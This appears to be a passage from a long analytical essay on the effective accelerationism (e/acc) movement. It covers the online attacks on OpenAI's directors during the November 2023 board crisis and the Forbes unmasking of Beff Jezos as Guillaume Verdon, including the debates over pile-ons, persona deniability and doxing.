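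Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that e/acc was "a balm" for highly paid researchers whose work would take away other people's jobs, because it gave them "a cosmic story" in which they were heroes. This may be true of some of them, but it is a guess about their motives. It doesn't apply to Doricko, who did not have such a job.

Nadia Asparouhova defended e/acc's mood in The New Atlantis. She accepted that e/acc "may not offer the roadmap", but thought it marked a change that was "long overdue" after years of gloom. She argued that technologists needed to recover some confidence before they could plan anything ambitious. She still described e/acc as a response to pessimism and a source of pride when she appeared on Marketplace's *Trump’s election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt*.

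Her own history of the industry makes this defence harder to accept. She borrows a distinction from the investor Peter Thiel between definite optimists, who picture a better future and work to build it, and indefinite optimists, who merely expect things to improve. In her account, indefinite optimism got technology companies into trouble in the 2010s because they were too cheerful to notice how angry people had become. One of her examples is a programmer who taught a homeless man to code in 2013 and had no other plan when the man was still homeless two years later. She even treats Andreessen's 2011 essay "Why Software Is Eating the World" as an early sign of the problem. If confidence without a plan caused the backlash, more of it could make the backlash worse.

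Asparouhova answers that the new optimists are more practical. She points to GrowSF, which campaigns for homeless shelters and subway tunnels in San Francisco. Chris Prucha, the Notion co-founder, told Steinberg that the group was e/acc's "first physical manifestation". But Asparouhova also says that not all of these efforts are associated with e/acc, and the progress movement she describes began in 2019, three years before Beff's announcement. The people behind these plans might have made them without e/acc.

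Andreessen hasn't backed away from the essay. In August 2025 his firm posted Andreessen and Ellis's *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025), a podcast episode that covers e/acc's thermodynamic roots. On January 1, 2026, the firm reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023) under the heading "Perennial", with a link to the full text.

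In the essay, Andreessen said that techno-optimism was "not a political philosophy", but he told Pethokoukis in the interview that if he knew your opinion on nuclear power, he basically knew "all of your other political views". That claim fits Klein poorly, since Klein wants far more building but can't stand the manifesto's style. When Pethokoukis asked Andreessen whether he was the real utopian, he replied that technologists are "deeply flawed", and that so are the technologies they build. Most people who test AI systems for a living would agree, though he had put their "risk management" on his list of enemies.

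## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023: attacks on the directors

Andreessen had written in his manifesto that his enemies were ideas, not people. A month after he published it, four directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and e/acc supporters blamed the directors.

### The five days

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. Its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, making sure that AGI benefits everyone, but not to investors. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board removed Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and respected AI scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a 31-year-old AI policy academic. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism.

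OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quit in solidarity with Altman. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her on Sunday with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back, according to the University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*. Sutskever signed their letter and wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal. On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and D'Angelo kept his. Shear, who had held the job for about 72 hours, said he was "deeply pleased" with the result, as Chloe Taylor reported in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement* (2023).

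### "This was always their plan"

The board didn't say what Altman had been less than candid about, and many people assumed the dispute was about AI safety. Dodds quotes Christian Lewis, a young AI entrepreneur and e/acc supporter, who posted eight hours after the dismissal, "We really are at war now. This is the doomer terrorist opening salvo."

On Saturday afternoon Andreessen posted "E/acc!" He spent the weekend sharing posts that presented the firing as a victory for "safetyists", "doomers" and "decels", according to Vice's *‘I’m a Doomer’*. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) attributes one of the threads he shared to Matt Parlmer, who runs a company in Michigan. Parlmer told "doomer people" that after this "ridiculous stunt" everybody was ready to bounce them "out of polite sane person company for quite some time".

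Beff Jezos, whose real name was not yet public, replied to Parlmer. "This was always their plan", he wrote. "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He predicted that nobody would trust effective altruists or doomers again, and ended with advice: "Make sure your board is e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined, anons." Addressing this to "anons" makes it partly a joke, since most anonymous Twitter users don't have a board. But some of his readers ran startups, and he was telling them to choose directors by affiliation, regardless of what those directors had done.

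The dates don't fit the infiltration story very well. McCauley joined the nonprofit's board in November 2018, before its leaders created a for-profit arm under it in 2019. Toner joined in 2021, so the dates alone don't rule out the theory in her case.

People outside e/acc also called the dismissal a coup. The Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) describes "a surprise coup", and The Free Press wrote of a "failed coup". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup". E/acc supporters were more distinctive in treating a decision by four people, two of whom had no obvious connection to effective altruism, as the work of everyone who worried about AI.

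### How a pile-on forms

On Sunday night, the directors gave their critics someone to attack by appointing Shear, who had spent the previous year posting frankly about AI.

Next, people search the target's old tweets for words such as "doomer" or "Microsoft", which takes a minute or two. The quotations they find may be genuine and still mislead. In April 2023 Shear described e/acc as "the movement that rejects reality", and in July he called himself a techno-optimist. In August, replying to a user who had called fear of AI "primitive", he wrote that he was a doomer and "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI. In September he said that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, he would like a speed of 1 or 2, whereas a pause would mean 0. Vice reported all of this, but its headline quoted only "I'm a Doomer", so anyone who read no further would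 have missed that he agreed with e/acc about nearly every other technology.

Then an account with many followers spreads the accusation. In the Parlmer thread, for example, Parlmer accused the doomers of a stupid stunt, Beff recast the stunt as a long-standing plot in his reply, and Andreessen brought the thread to his own followers, most of whom had probably never heard of Parlmer.

Smaller accounts then join in. Once a hundred people have called someone a doomer, the next person has to be funnier or harsher to get noticed, so the mockery tends to get worse. Each person may spend only half a minute on a post, but the target receives all of them. Joining in also shows a person's friends whose side they are on, and a feed that promotes posts that get replies can bring in still more people.

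Many participants sincerely believe that they're punishing someone who deserves it. *When Online Harassment Is Perceived as Justified* (Blackwell, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how people who see no other way to punish an offence online fall back on their own moral codes. They often resort to personal attacks, public shaming and exposing private information. Someone who believed that terrorists had just seized the world's leading AI company could easily consider a few insults a mild response.

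Finally, press coverage brings the quarrel a new audience and gives the participants new material. In Shear's case, journalists found much of that material themselves. Chloe Taylor (2023), in *OpenAI’s new CEO once labeled himself ‘super opinionated’*, reported that he had once likened working for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest partner, to selling his soul. 404 Media reported in a headline on its *Emmett Shear* page that he had been a character in a Harry Potter fan fiction popular with effective altruists. The same page gave his p(doom) as 5 to 50 percent.

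Gizmodo brought up an old tweet in which Shear said companies could automate the job of chief executive, and added, "Given his performance this weekend, you can see why." It also blamed the board for not checking his posts, and called a "basic sweep-and-delete approach" essential for an incoming executive. This is strange advice from a news site, because following it would have meant deleting the public evidence of Shear's views just as he took a powerful job.

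Nobody seems to have traced the whole sequence for any one target that weekend. Andreessen's reposts show how an accusation spread and the articles about Shear how old remarks resurfaced, but the hundreds of small replies that make up most of a pile-on are poorly documented.

### Who attacked whom

If an attack counts as e/acc's only when its author used the tag or a source identifies the author as a supporter, the attacks by Lewis, Andreessen and Beff count. Parlmer's post closely matches e/acc's style, but Lichtenberg's article doesn't show that Parlmer belonged to the movement. Nor does it show that Whole Mars Catalogue, an Elon Musk fan account that posted "The doomers won", belonged to it. That weekend Lichtenberg described Musk as the surprising leader of the doomers, so people who divided everyone into two camps disagreed about who was in each.

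Investors were at least as hostile as the e/acc accounts and more specific. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the board members' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have delayed the benefits of AI for the whole world. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and ally of Musk, wanted Altman reinstated, the directors replaced by founders and investors with "skin in the game", and the nonprofit turned into an ordinary company.

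It would be a mistake to count the employees' letter demanding the board's resignation as an e/acc attack. An unnamed source told The Free Press that almost all the employees who threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset", but that is one person's description of what hundreds of others believed. The employees also had simpler reasons to sign, such as wanting their employer to survive. Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, later testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

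The posts quoted from Lewis, Andreessen and Beff attack "doomers" and "EAs" in general, and none of them names Toner, McCauley or Shear. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, says that Toner quickly acquired a "less-than-flattering rap online", but the only attack she quotes, Khosla's, is on the board members as a group. Quoted posts that mention McCauley by name are hard to find. E/acc accounts clearly helped create the story that cast the directors as villains, but there is much less evidence that they attacked Toner and McCauley personally.

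The attacks also differed in seriousness. Sacks criticised the board's structure, and others complained that the directors had acted hastily and explained nothing. The fan-fiction headline and the remark about automating Shear's job were ridicule. Parlmer's post and Beff's advice went further by encouraging people to exclude others for their beliefs. An effective altruist with no connection to OpenAI could have lost a board seat at another startup if its founder had followed Beff's advice. Lewis called people terrorists over a personnel decision, though he probably didn't expect anyone to take him literally.

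Nobody appears to have documented a threat of violence against any of the three. Toner did complain of an "intimidation tactic", which the headline of Robison's article could suggest happened online, but she was describing a lawyer for OpenAI. According to Toner, he told her that the dismissal might bring the company down and that she would be in breach of her legal duties if she didn't resign at once. There may still have been threats of violence, since people who receive them often keep quiet.

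### Was it a "safety coup"?

e/acc supporters claimed that people who feared AI had used their seats on the board to slow it down. Shear, who did want to slow AI down, contradicted this when he announced that he was taking the job. He wrote that "the board did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that he wouldn't have accepted without its support for selling OpenAI's models. After she stepped down, Toner wrote on X that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

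Both of them had an interest in calming things down, so a sceptic could reasonably have waited for more evidence. The new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors acted because of a loss of trust between them and Altman, not because of worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work or its finances.

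The summary is imperfect evidence, because OpenAI didn't release the full report and had reason to welcome a finding that its products weren't the problem. The review only partly vindicated Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", although his conduct "did not mandate removal". O'Brien and Hadero reported that Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters the old board had acted in good faith. WilmerHale also supported the more sober complaints about the directors, that they had rushed, had given the most affected people no warning, and hadn't carried out a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns.

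Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (quoted in Fortune, 2024). She also accused him of lying to other directors to push her off the board after she published a research paper, which she thought the press had "way overplayed". She said he had several times given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well the processes were working.

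That interview brought a second round of attacks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, defended Toner in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He describes a thread on X, seen about 200,000 times, in which an anonymous user accused her of "outright lying". The user contrasted her statement that the directors hadn't wanted OpenAI to fall apart with an earlier one that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Marcus answers that directors must be prepared to do things in the worst case that they would prefer not to do. He's right that the two statements are compatible, though the earlier one understandably alarmed people whose jobs were at stake. He doesn't connect the thread's author with e/acc.

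Bret Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, replied to the former directors in The Economist. According to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they rejected the idea that safety concerns had required Altman's removal. Marcus calls this a straw man, because Toner's complaint was about honesty. He adds that honesty and safety are connected, since a board can't do much about safety if it can't believe its chief executive.

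The fullest evidence came from a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. At the 2026 trial, he confirmed writing the board a memo that described a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and McCauley said the board had "buckets of concerns".

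Altman disputed the accounts that made him seem dishonest and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But Musk was suing over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict didn't settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

Sutskever and Murati are important witnesses because neither was one of the two directors with ties to effective altruism. The main documents behind the dismissal came from Sutskever, a co-founder who had wanted Altman out for a year, which makes an EA plot unlikely.

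Still, the "safety coup" story had some basis. Two of the four directors had links to EA, and the nonprofit could put the whole business at risk for the sake of its mission. Safety was also part of why trust mattered. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". She and Toner described the firing as "an effort to salvage this self-regulatory structure" in an essay for The Economist, quoted in The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Board Found Out About the Launch of ChatGPT on Twitter*.

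Beff could have used one claim from Sutskever's deposition. Sutskever said that over the weekend the board had discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival known for emphasizing safety, and that the other directors were much more supportive than he was. He remembered Toner as the most supportive, though he didn't know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first. Marketing AI Institute reports that she quickly called this account false, saying that she hadn't arranged the call with Anthropic and that he was wrong about the others' support. Even if Sutskever remembered correctly, a merger would have changed who led the work without stopping it, because Anthropic was racing to build the same technology.

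Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that she had worried because the new directors didn't have the same kind of safety experience as the old ones. At the end of 2024 the company told her it was dissolving her team. People who cared about AI safety therefore had good reason to regret the directors' defeat, but this doesn't mean the directors had acted to slow AI down.

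The claims that the doomers had planned the crisis and had won were wrong. Emmett Shear, the doomer whom the board put in charge, helped negotiate Altman's return. On Friday night it was reasonable to guess that the board had dismissed Altman over safety, and Lichtenberg wrote on Sunday that several news reports suggested the same. That guess became harder to defend after Shear's statement, but in December The Free Press was still calling the crisis "an ideological contest between two competing visions of the future".

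### Were the directors fair targets?

Someone might defend the attacks by arguing that people with as much power as the directors should expect harsh criticism and some jokes. The directors had removed the head of the world's best-known AI company without a proper explanation, and their decision endangered hundreds of jobs and billions of dollars of other people's money. No voter or shareholder had chosen them.

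This is a good defence of criticising what the directors did. It was also fair to ask whether Toner's beliefs about AI had influenced her vote, because a director who thinks a technology could kill everyone may judge its maker differently. Reading Shear's old posts about AI was fair too, since he had just taken charge of a company building it, but his appearance in a Harry Potter story had no bearing on how he would run OpenAI. The directors' power doesn't excuse calling them terrorists or accusing them of infiltration without evidence, and it gives no reason to attack effective altruists who weren't on the board. The defence would be weaker still for attacks on people with little power, such as some of the advisers attacked over a California AI bill in 2024.

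The directors also had less power than they appeared to. Altman later said on a podcast that the board "had the legal ability to fire me", but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. California Insider reports that Musk's side raised the subject at the trial. Most of the staff and some of the richest investors in the industry opposed Toner and McCauley, who were off the board within five days.

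Neither Toner nor McCauley has focused on online abuse in her account. Toner has mostly talked about Altman's conduct, and in her post on leaving, she said she had "enormous respect for the OpenAI team". She and McCauley wrote that letting a nonprofit board protect the company's mission had been worth trying, but "Unfortunately it didn't work."

In a later interview, Segan's *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars*, Shear accuses Beff of "memetic warfare", by which he means presenting an unpopular idea, that machines may replace us, in a cheerful form that technologists would like. He thinks this backfired. Investors such as Garry Tan adopted the label without the idea, and they had so much more influence than Beff that, as Shear describes it, "e/acc" came to mean little more than liking technology: "Like I'm an e/acc now. Technology's awesome."

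He is annoyed that people now use the same word for opposite beliefs about how powerful AI will become. He calls labels "rallying flags for tribes" and thinks people often choose a label first and their opinions afterwards, so he keeps both "e/acc" and the pause symbol, which some opponents of e/acc display, out of his Twitter profile. He had been less careful about labels in August 2023, when he began a reply to a stranger with "I'm a doomer".

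## The unmasking of Beff Jezos: irony, pseudonyms and deniability

Emmett Shear had written about AI under his own name, so journalists could find "I'm a doomer" within hours of his appointment. Beff Jezos's critics had no real name to search for until Forbes published "Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?" on the night of Friday, December 1, 2023, two weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The reporter, Emily Baker-White, named him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded an AI hardware startup, Extropic, in 2022.

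### How Forbes identified him

Forbes wrote that it first matched details Beff had revealed about himself with publicly available facts about Verdon. It then asked Catalin Grigoras, director of the National Center for Media Forensics, to compare recordings of Beff with talks Verdon had given under his own name. There was plenty of Beff's speech to compare because the movement he founded had grown up in Twitter's audio rooms.

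Verdon described the same events on the Lex Fridman Podcast that month. He said a reporter approached him on the Thursday with incomplete information, and then Forbes staff pooled their notes "and now they had way too much". He said they had gone through company filings with the US securities regulator and looked at his private Facebook account, which seems to conflict with "publicly available facts". They also contacted his investors, who warned him that the story was coming. This frightened him, since investors are the closest thing a founder has to a boss.

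Forbes reported that the speaker in one recording of Jezos was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than to be any other person. This sounds like near-certainty, but voice examiners normally report a *likelihood ratio*, which means something narrower. It compares the probability of finding two voices this similar if one person made both recordings with the probability of finding it if two different people did. The ratio measures only the strength of the voice evidence. To work out how likely it is that Verdon was Beff, a reader has to combine it with everything else:

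odds after the voice comparison = odds before it × likelihood ratio

If the biographical clues had left 1,000 equally plausible candidates, the odds against Verdon being Jezos would have been 999 to 1, and the voice evidence would have changed them to roughly 3,000 to 1 in favour. If Forbes had started with no clues and treated all eight billion people alive as equally plausible, the same voice evidence would have left the odds at about 2,700 to 1 against. Nobody would start there, but the example shows how much the final odds depended on the ordinary detective work that came first.

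The ratio also depends on whose voices the examiner uses for comparison. Verdon is a French Canadian from Montreal, so if the comparison voices included few French Canadians, features he shares with many people from Quebec would have looked more distinctive than they are. Such a comparison almost certainly can't justify a ratio stated to seven digits. A voice match can also show only who was speaking in an audio room, not who typed the posts, and several people could in principle have shared the account.

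Verdon confirmed that Forbes had identified him correctly. He posted that he had started the account "to spread hope, optimism, and a will to build the future" and as an outlet, since his work was secret. He then introduced Extropic, the startup he had been keeping quiet, and called it "our AI Manhattan project". The company announced a seed investment of $14.1 million, earlier than he had planned. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of e/acc, wrote in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* that admitting his identity and promoting the startup was "totally the right strategic play". Forbes had reported that the account had 50,000 followers, while Santiago Cortés, writing soon afterwards, put the number at 67,100.

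### "Beff is just the character"

Verdon had good reason to sound harmless when he told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that algorithms amplified Beff's intensity. He later said he had come forward because "they had me cornered". In *e/acc memelord Beff Jezos, doxxed*, Deana took this to show that he was "in on the joke" but very serious about speeding up AI. Her newsletter also reported that he had funded the startup with profits from NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, and that its investors included Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur best known for his efforts to avoid aging.

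Guillaume Verdon has given different explanations for the Beff Jezos account. In 2023 he said he had opened it to relieve the pressure of being accountable for everything he said. He had found that guarding his speech at work was narrowing his thoughts. He also wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job or his record, and he enjoyed building a following from nothing, like a player restarting a video game he has already beaten.

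In July 2026 he gave a more practical reason for the name. He told Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, and two documentary makers that he was working at Google's secretive research division when he created the account. He said he chose "Beff Jezos" so that people would associate him with Amazon, and in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* he calls the name "perfect cover". The swapped initials may have been a disguise as well as a joke, though he gave this explanation more than four years later.

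He has consistently said that he built the ideology to spread. He told Fridman that he and his allies had been "engineering what we call high memetic fitness packets of information", meaning messages designed to be repeated. In the Manifold interview, he said Twitter's algorithm rewarded people for violently agreeing or disagreeing, so opinion on any subject settled into two extremes. AI safety already occupied one extreme, so he decided to use an "instrumental character" to take the other, wherever his own views lay between safety and unfettered acceleration. He said a long, nuanced tweet takes forever and gets few readers, whereas he can send out a hundred short ones in a day.

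This amounts to an admission that Beff sometimes went further than Verdon believed. But Verdon doesn't say how much further or in which posts, and he has never quite called Beff an act. He told Hsu's colleagues that the persona wasn't "kayfabe or LARP" (a wrestler's pretence or a role-playing game). In 2023 he said he had at first thought "Beff is just the character", whose opinions were his own taken "to a bit more extreme". Then people who met him insisted he really was Beff. By the time Forbes called, he said, the two were already merging in his mind, and now they had "fully merged".

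Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos, recommends that young people try a second account, because someone with twenty followers can test half-formed thoughts with little at stake. That is a good argument for a small account, but it applies less well to his own. By November 2023, when he was telling founders as Beff to choose their directors by affiliation, the account had tens of thousands of followers, some of whom ran companies.

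### Three ways to disown a post

Verdon's tweet announcing e/acc, posted as Beff Jezos and quoted in The New Atlantis, called the movement a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He described its playful tone to Fridman as "meta-irony", in which outsiders are "not sure if they're serious or not". A fair reader shouldn't treat every word of such a tweet as a considered belief, or cite the "schizosphere" line as a confession about the movement's mental health. Verdon can disown the phrasing as a joke, but the tweet also made a real invitation to join. People accepted it, and he then wrote them a statement of principles and spent years recruiting more.

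Forbes quoted Beff as calling the media a "vector for cybernetic control of culture", and reported his claim that institutions are too far gone to rescue. Verdon's remarks about amplification allow him to attribute both statements to the character and back away from them. One way to test whether he holds these views is to look at what he says in his own voice in long interviews. He told Fridman that the "traditional apparatus" exposes people who challenge it in order to suppress their speech. In 2026 he told the Manifold interviewers that governments are the slowest and arguably the worst at making policy, because badly run governments, unlike badly run companies, usually survive. That is less sweeping than saying institutions are beyond saving, and he gives a reason for it. So it would be fair to attribute to Verdon himself a deep distrust of government and the press, but perhaps not the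 claim that no institution can recover.

It is also hard for Verdon to blame the character for what it said if he takes credit for its effect on policy. He says he used Beff to fight a "memetic war for real estate in people's minds", because opinion shapes policy and he wanted to prevent heavy regulation of AI. "And we won, right?" he said in 2026, adding, "At least for now."

Verdon presented e/acc as a movement with no leader. As Beff, he described it as a "memetic optimism virus", in a line that Fridman read back to him, and said it spreads "in a decentralized fashion". He added that there was "no formal org whatsoever", that he only put out tweets and blog posts, and that anyone who disliked part of e/acc could start a rival version. He contrasted this with cults, which punish people for leaving.

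Most of this is true, and it protects him from some unfair charges. When Christian Lewis called the dismissal of Altman a "doomer terrorist opening salvo", Verdon hadn't told him to. But even in a movement without an organisation, some people's words can count for more than others'. Bayeslord once announced that he didn't want to see "a single tweet" misdescribing the movement's view of alignment, which is not how an ordinary member talks. Verdon told Fridman that executives at AI companies "really cared what our community thought" about their plans. He also said that having many variants of e/acc was tactically useful because they made it "very hard to pinpoint and stop". Verdon should answer for his own posts and for the advice he gave his followers, such as that about boards. One might also expect him to object when a prominent supporter does something ugly in the movement's name, since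 he readily objects to other things.

### Does repetition show sincerity?

One way to handle all three excuses is to treat a statement as sincere if the speaker keeps repeating it and acts on it. Hsu's interview with Verdon contains a brief example. Asked what he says to someone at a party who fears that AI will kill everyone, Verdon replied that he asks whether they have an anxiety disorder. He immediately took this back ("No, no"), but when Hsu said that most of them do, Verdon agreed: "Most of them do."

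He then argued at some length that doomers can't bear uncertainty and want to control the future to relieve it. In 2023 he had told Fridman that people of "higher neuroticism" imagine everything going wrong and mistake this for an unbiased estimate. He evidently meant the joke about anxiety. A critic may treat it as his actual view, and may point out that a person's anxiety has no bearing on whether their argument is sound.

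The rule also applies to a more serious accusation. During the OpenAI crisis Beff wrote of effective altruists, "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt.", which could have been only a performance by the persona. A few weeks later, speaking as Verdon, he told Fridman that effective altruists influenced most AI organisations and were "literally controlling the board of OpenAI". By then the two directors with ties to effective altruism had lost their seats. Verdon should answer for this mistake because he made the accusation as himself.

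Repetition can also protect a speaker by showing which version of a claim he keeps returning to. In December 2023 Beff thought the most likely future was one in which people augment themselves with AI, and in July 2026 he told Manifold that he expected some people to stay biological, others to merge with machines and some minds to be wholly artificial. He was "at peace with all these paths". Critics sometimes say that he wants machines to replace people, and his 2022 notes do sound indifferent to biology. A reader can hold him to the view that human beings have no special claim on the future, which many people will find alarming enough, but that is different from wanting them gone. One commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* passed on a friend's recollection that Beff doesn't expect AI to exterminate humanity, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less.

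A repeated slogan may also be sincere without being literal. A banner at the movement's nightclub party read "Accelerate or Die". Verdon told Fridman a month later that "the options are to grow or die", and in 2026 he again said that people have a choice "to accelerate or die". The threat is milder in context, where people who refuse the technology are left behind by those who accept it. Verdon didn't object when Hsu remarked that they could always join the Amish, which implies that they would survive.

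Repetition is weakest as evidence of Verdon's beliefs when it happens on Twitter. He says he posted in whatever style got views, so he may have repeated insults only because earlier ones did well. A claim he repeats in a long conversation, where he gains nothing by being combative, is better evidence than one he posts every day.

Action seems to be more reliable evidence of belief because it requires sacrifice. Verdon left a secure career to start a company that builds computers that exploit thermodynamic noise, which shows that he takes the physics of computing seriously. But he founded it at about the time he wrote that thermodynamics should guide civilisation, so every post about the second law also advertised the general idea behind his product. Starting the company is much weaker evidence that he thinks people can learn how to live from physics, since a founder could build the same machine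 without believing that.

### Was it doxing?

Mike Solana of Pirate Wires accused Forbes of doxing Verdon (roughly, publishing private information about him against his will) the day after the article appeared. He argued that Verdon, an early-stage founder with 50,000 followers, had "so little influence or power", and that Forbes had interviewed him "under extreme emotional duress". Solana had seen emails in which Baker-White said that she and her editors had judged the exposure to be in the public interest. He thought this made matters worse, because it meant that exposing people was the policy of Forbes's technology team and not one reporter's lapse. He suspected that the real targets were Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, and asked whether anyone in tech should speak to Forbes again.

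Forbes had said in the article that it believed naming Verdon was in the public interest "as Jezos's influence grows". It also denied that naming him was doxing, which it defined as malicious harassment that reveals private details such as an address or phone number, rather than the name behind an account of public note. Alex Konrad, a Forbes journalist who contributed to the piece, defended it on X.

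Birdwatch Archive (2023) preserves a note that an X user wrote that weekend for the platform's crowd-sourced correction system. Few people may have seen it, because X shows such notes to the public only if enough raters with differing views find them helpful. The note defines doxing as publishing personally identifiable information online without consent, which Forbes plainly did. But Solana was right that the quarrel over the word distracted from the moral question of when a journalist may take away someone's anonymity.

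Some of the strongest objections came from people who thought Verdon was wrong about AI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, had been through a dispute over exposing his own name. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305* he said he had blocked Baker-White on X, would not link to Forbes for at least a year and would never give its journalists an interview. People who defended exposing him had said he was "asking for it" because he had revealed his name elsewhere. He hoped even they would object to Forbes using software to recognise a man's voice.

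Mowshowitz told Forbes not to expose people even if they advocate policies "likely to kill you". He saw nothing wrong with a pseudonym that builds a reputation, since its owner has something to lose. But he disagreed with Solana's complaint that Forbes had portrayed Verdon's ideas as extreme and as putting growth and technology before nearly everything else. Mowshowitz thought the description was fair and that Verdon would endorse it.

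Solana's claim that Verdon had little influence is hard to reconcile with what Verdon told Fridman. Explaining why anonymity mattered, Verdon said that his community kept the powerful in check and that executives paid attention to it. If he was right, Forbes had a case for identifying him. Verdon thought Forbes was treating 50,000 followers as a threshold, and he reasonably asked where the line should be. Follower counts are a poor test because an account can have a million followers and little influence.

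A better reason for exposing Verdon was that he had a financial interest in the argument. Beff campaigned against regulating AI, and before Forbes named him, readers didn't know that he ran an AI hardware company that stood to gain from a larger market. Now they can take that into account. In 2026, after predicting that his kind of computing would drive the industry's next boom, Verdon said, "Obviously, I'm biased here." Forbes could have reported the conflict of interest without naming him, by describing him as a former Google engineer with an AI hardware startup, but so few people were building thermodynamic computers that any further detail would probably have identified him.

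The argument that pseudonyms protect employees is strong, but it fits e/acc's supporters inside large technology companies better than it fits Verdon. An engineer who thinks her employer is lobbying for rules that will crush its smaller rivals can't safely say so under her own name. By December 2023 Verdon had left Google and was running his own company, so no manager could dismiss him, though he still feared that people would now know "where to apply pressure to silence me".

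Bayeslord was more exposed to that kind of harm. Verdon said his co-founder was still anonymous, "luckily and hopefully forever". A few days after the article, the two discussed the affair on Moment of Zen, where the topics included why journalists should get to decide who stays anonymous. Anyone who had spoken in an e/acc audio room and given a conference talk under their own name now knew that a journalist could compare the recordings. Some may have stopped speaking, though they are unlikely to have announced it.

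Pseudonyms also shift risk onto other people. When Beff accused effective altruists of infiltrating OpenAI, its directors were using their real names and had jobs and reputations that his followers could attack. Under his pseudonym, he risked at most losing an account. This is a reason to expect some restraint from pseudonymous writers who go after named people, but not a good reason to expose everyone who uses a pseudonym, since most of them attack nobody.

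### After the unmasking

Beff was no more polite after his real name became public. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, which appeared within days of the exposure, reports that he refused the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's offer of a debate and accused Patel of wanting to promote worthless cryptocurrencies. Patel then offered to debate live and without a moderator, but Beff still declined. He had already backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He later debated Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. Under *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, one commenter doubted that Leahy's persona was doing AI safety any good.

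The pseudonym also remained more prominent than the real name. At the end of December, four weeks after his real name became public, Mollman's headline in Fortune still called him "Beff Jezos". Adams and Hoffman (2024) put the real name in brackets in their title, *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, and billed him as "One guest, two identities". Hsu stumbled over "Verdon" in 2026 and explained, "I never think of him as anything other than Beff."

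The biggest change was where he argued. He had told Fridman that Twitter rewards polarisation and that the movement was now big enough for serious debate. He said it was polarising the industry so that people could eventually "have a conversation and find an optimum together". In 2026 he was still making much the same promise. At a conference in Berkeley full of people who disagreed with him, he told Manifold that the time had come for a synthesis of the two sides and that he wanted doomers to challenge him.

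He conceded there that he no longer favoured pure decentralisation and that some regulation of AI might eventually be reasonable, though he wanted none for now. But he also called doomerism a "mind virus", much as he had in 2023, and said that Anthropic was obsessed with building a "nefarious" AI that would dominate all others. His calm tone and explanations made this more pleasant to listen to than a tweet, but the accusations would have fitted in among Beff's posts.

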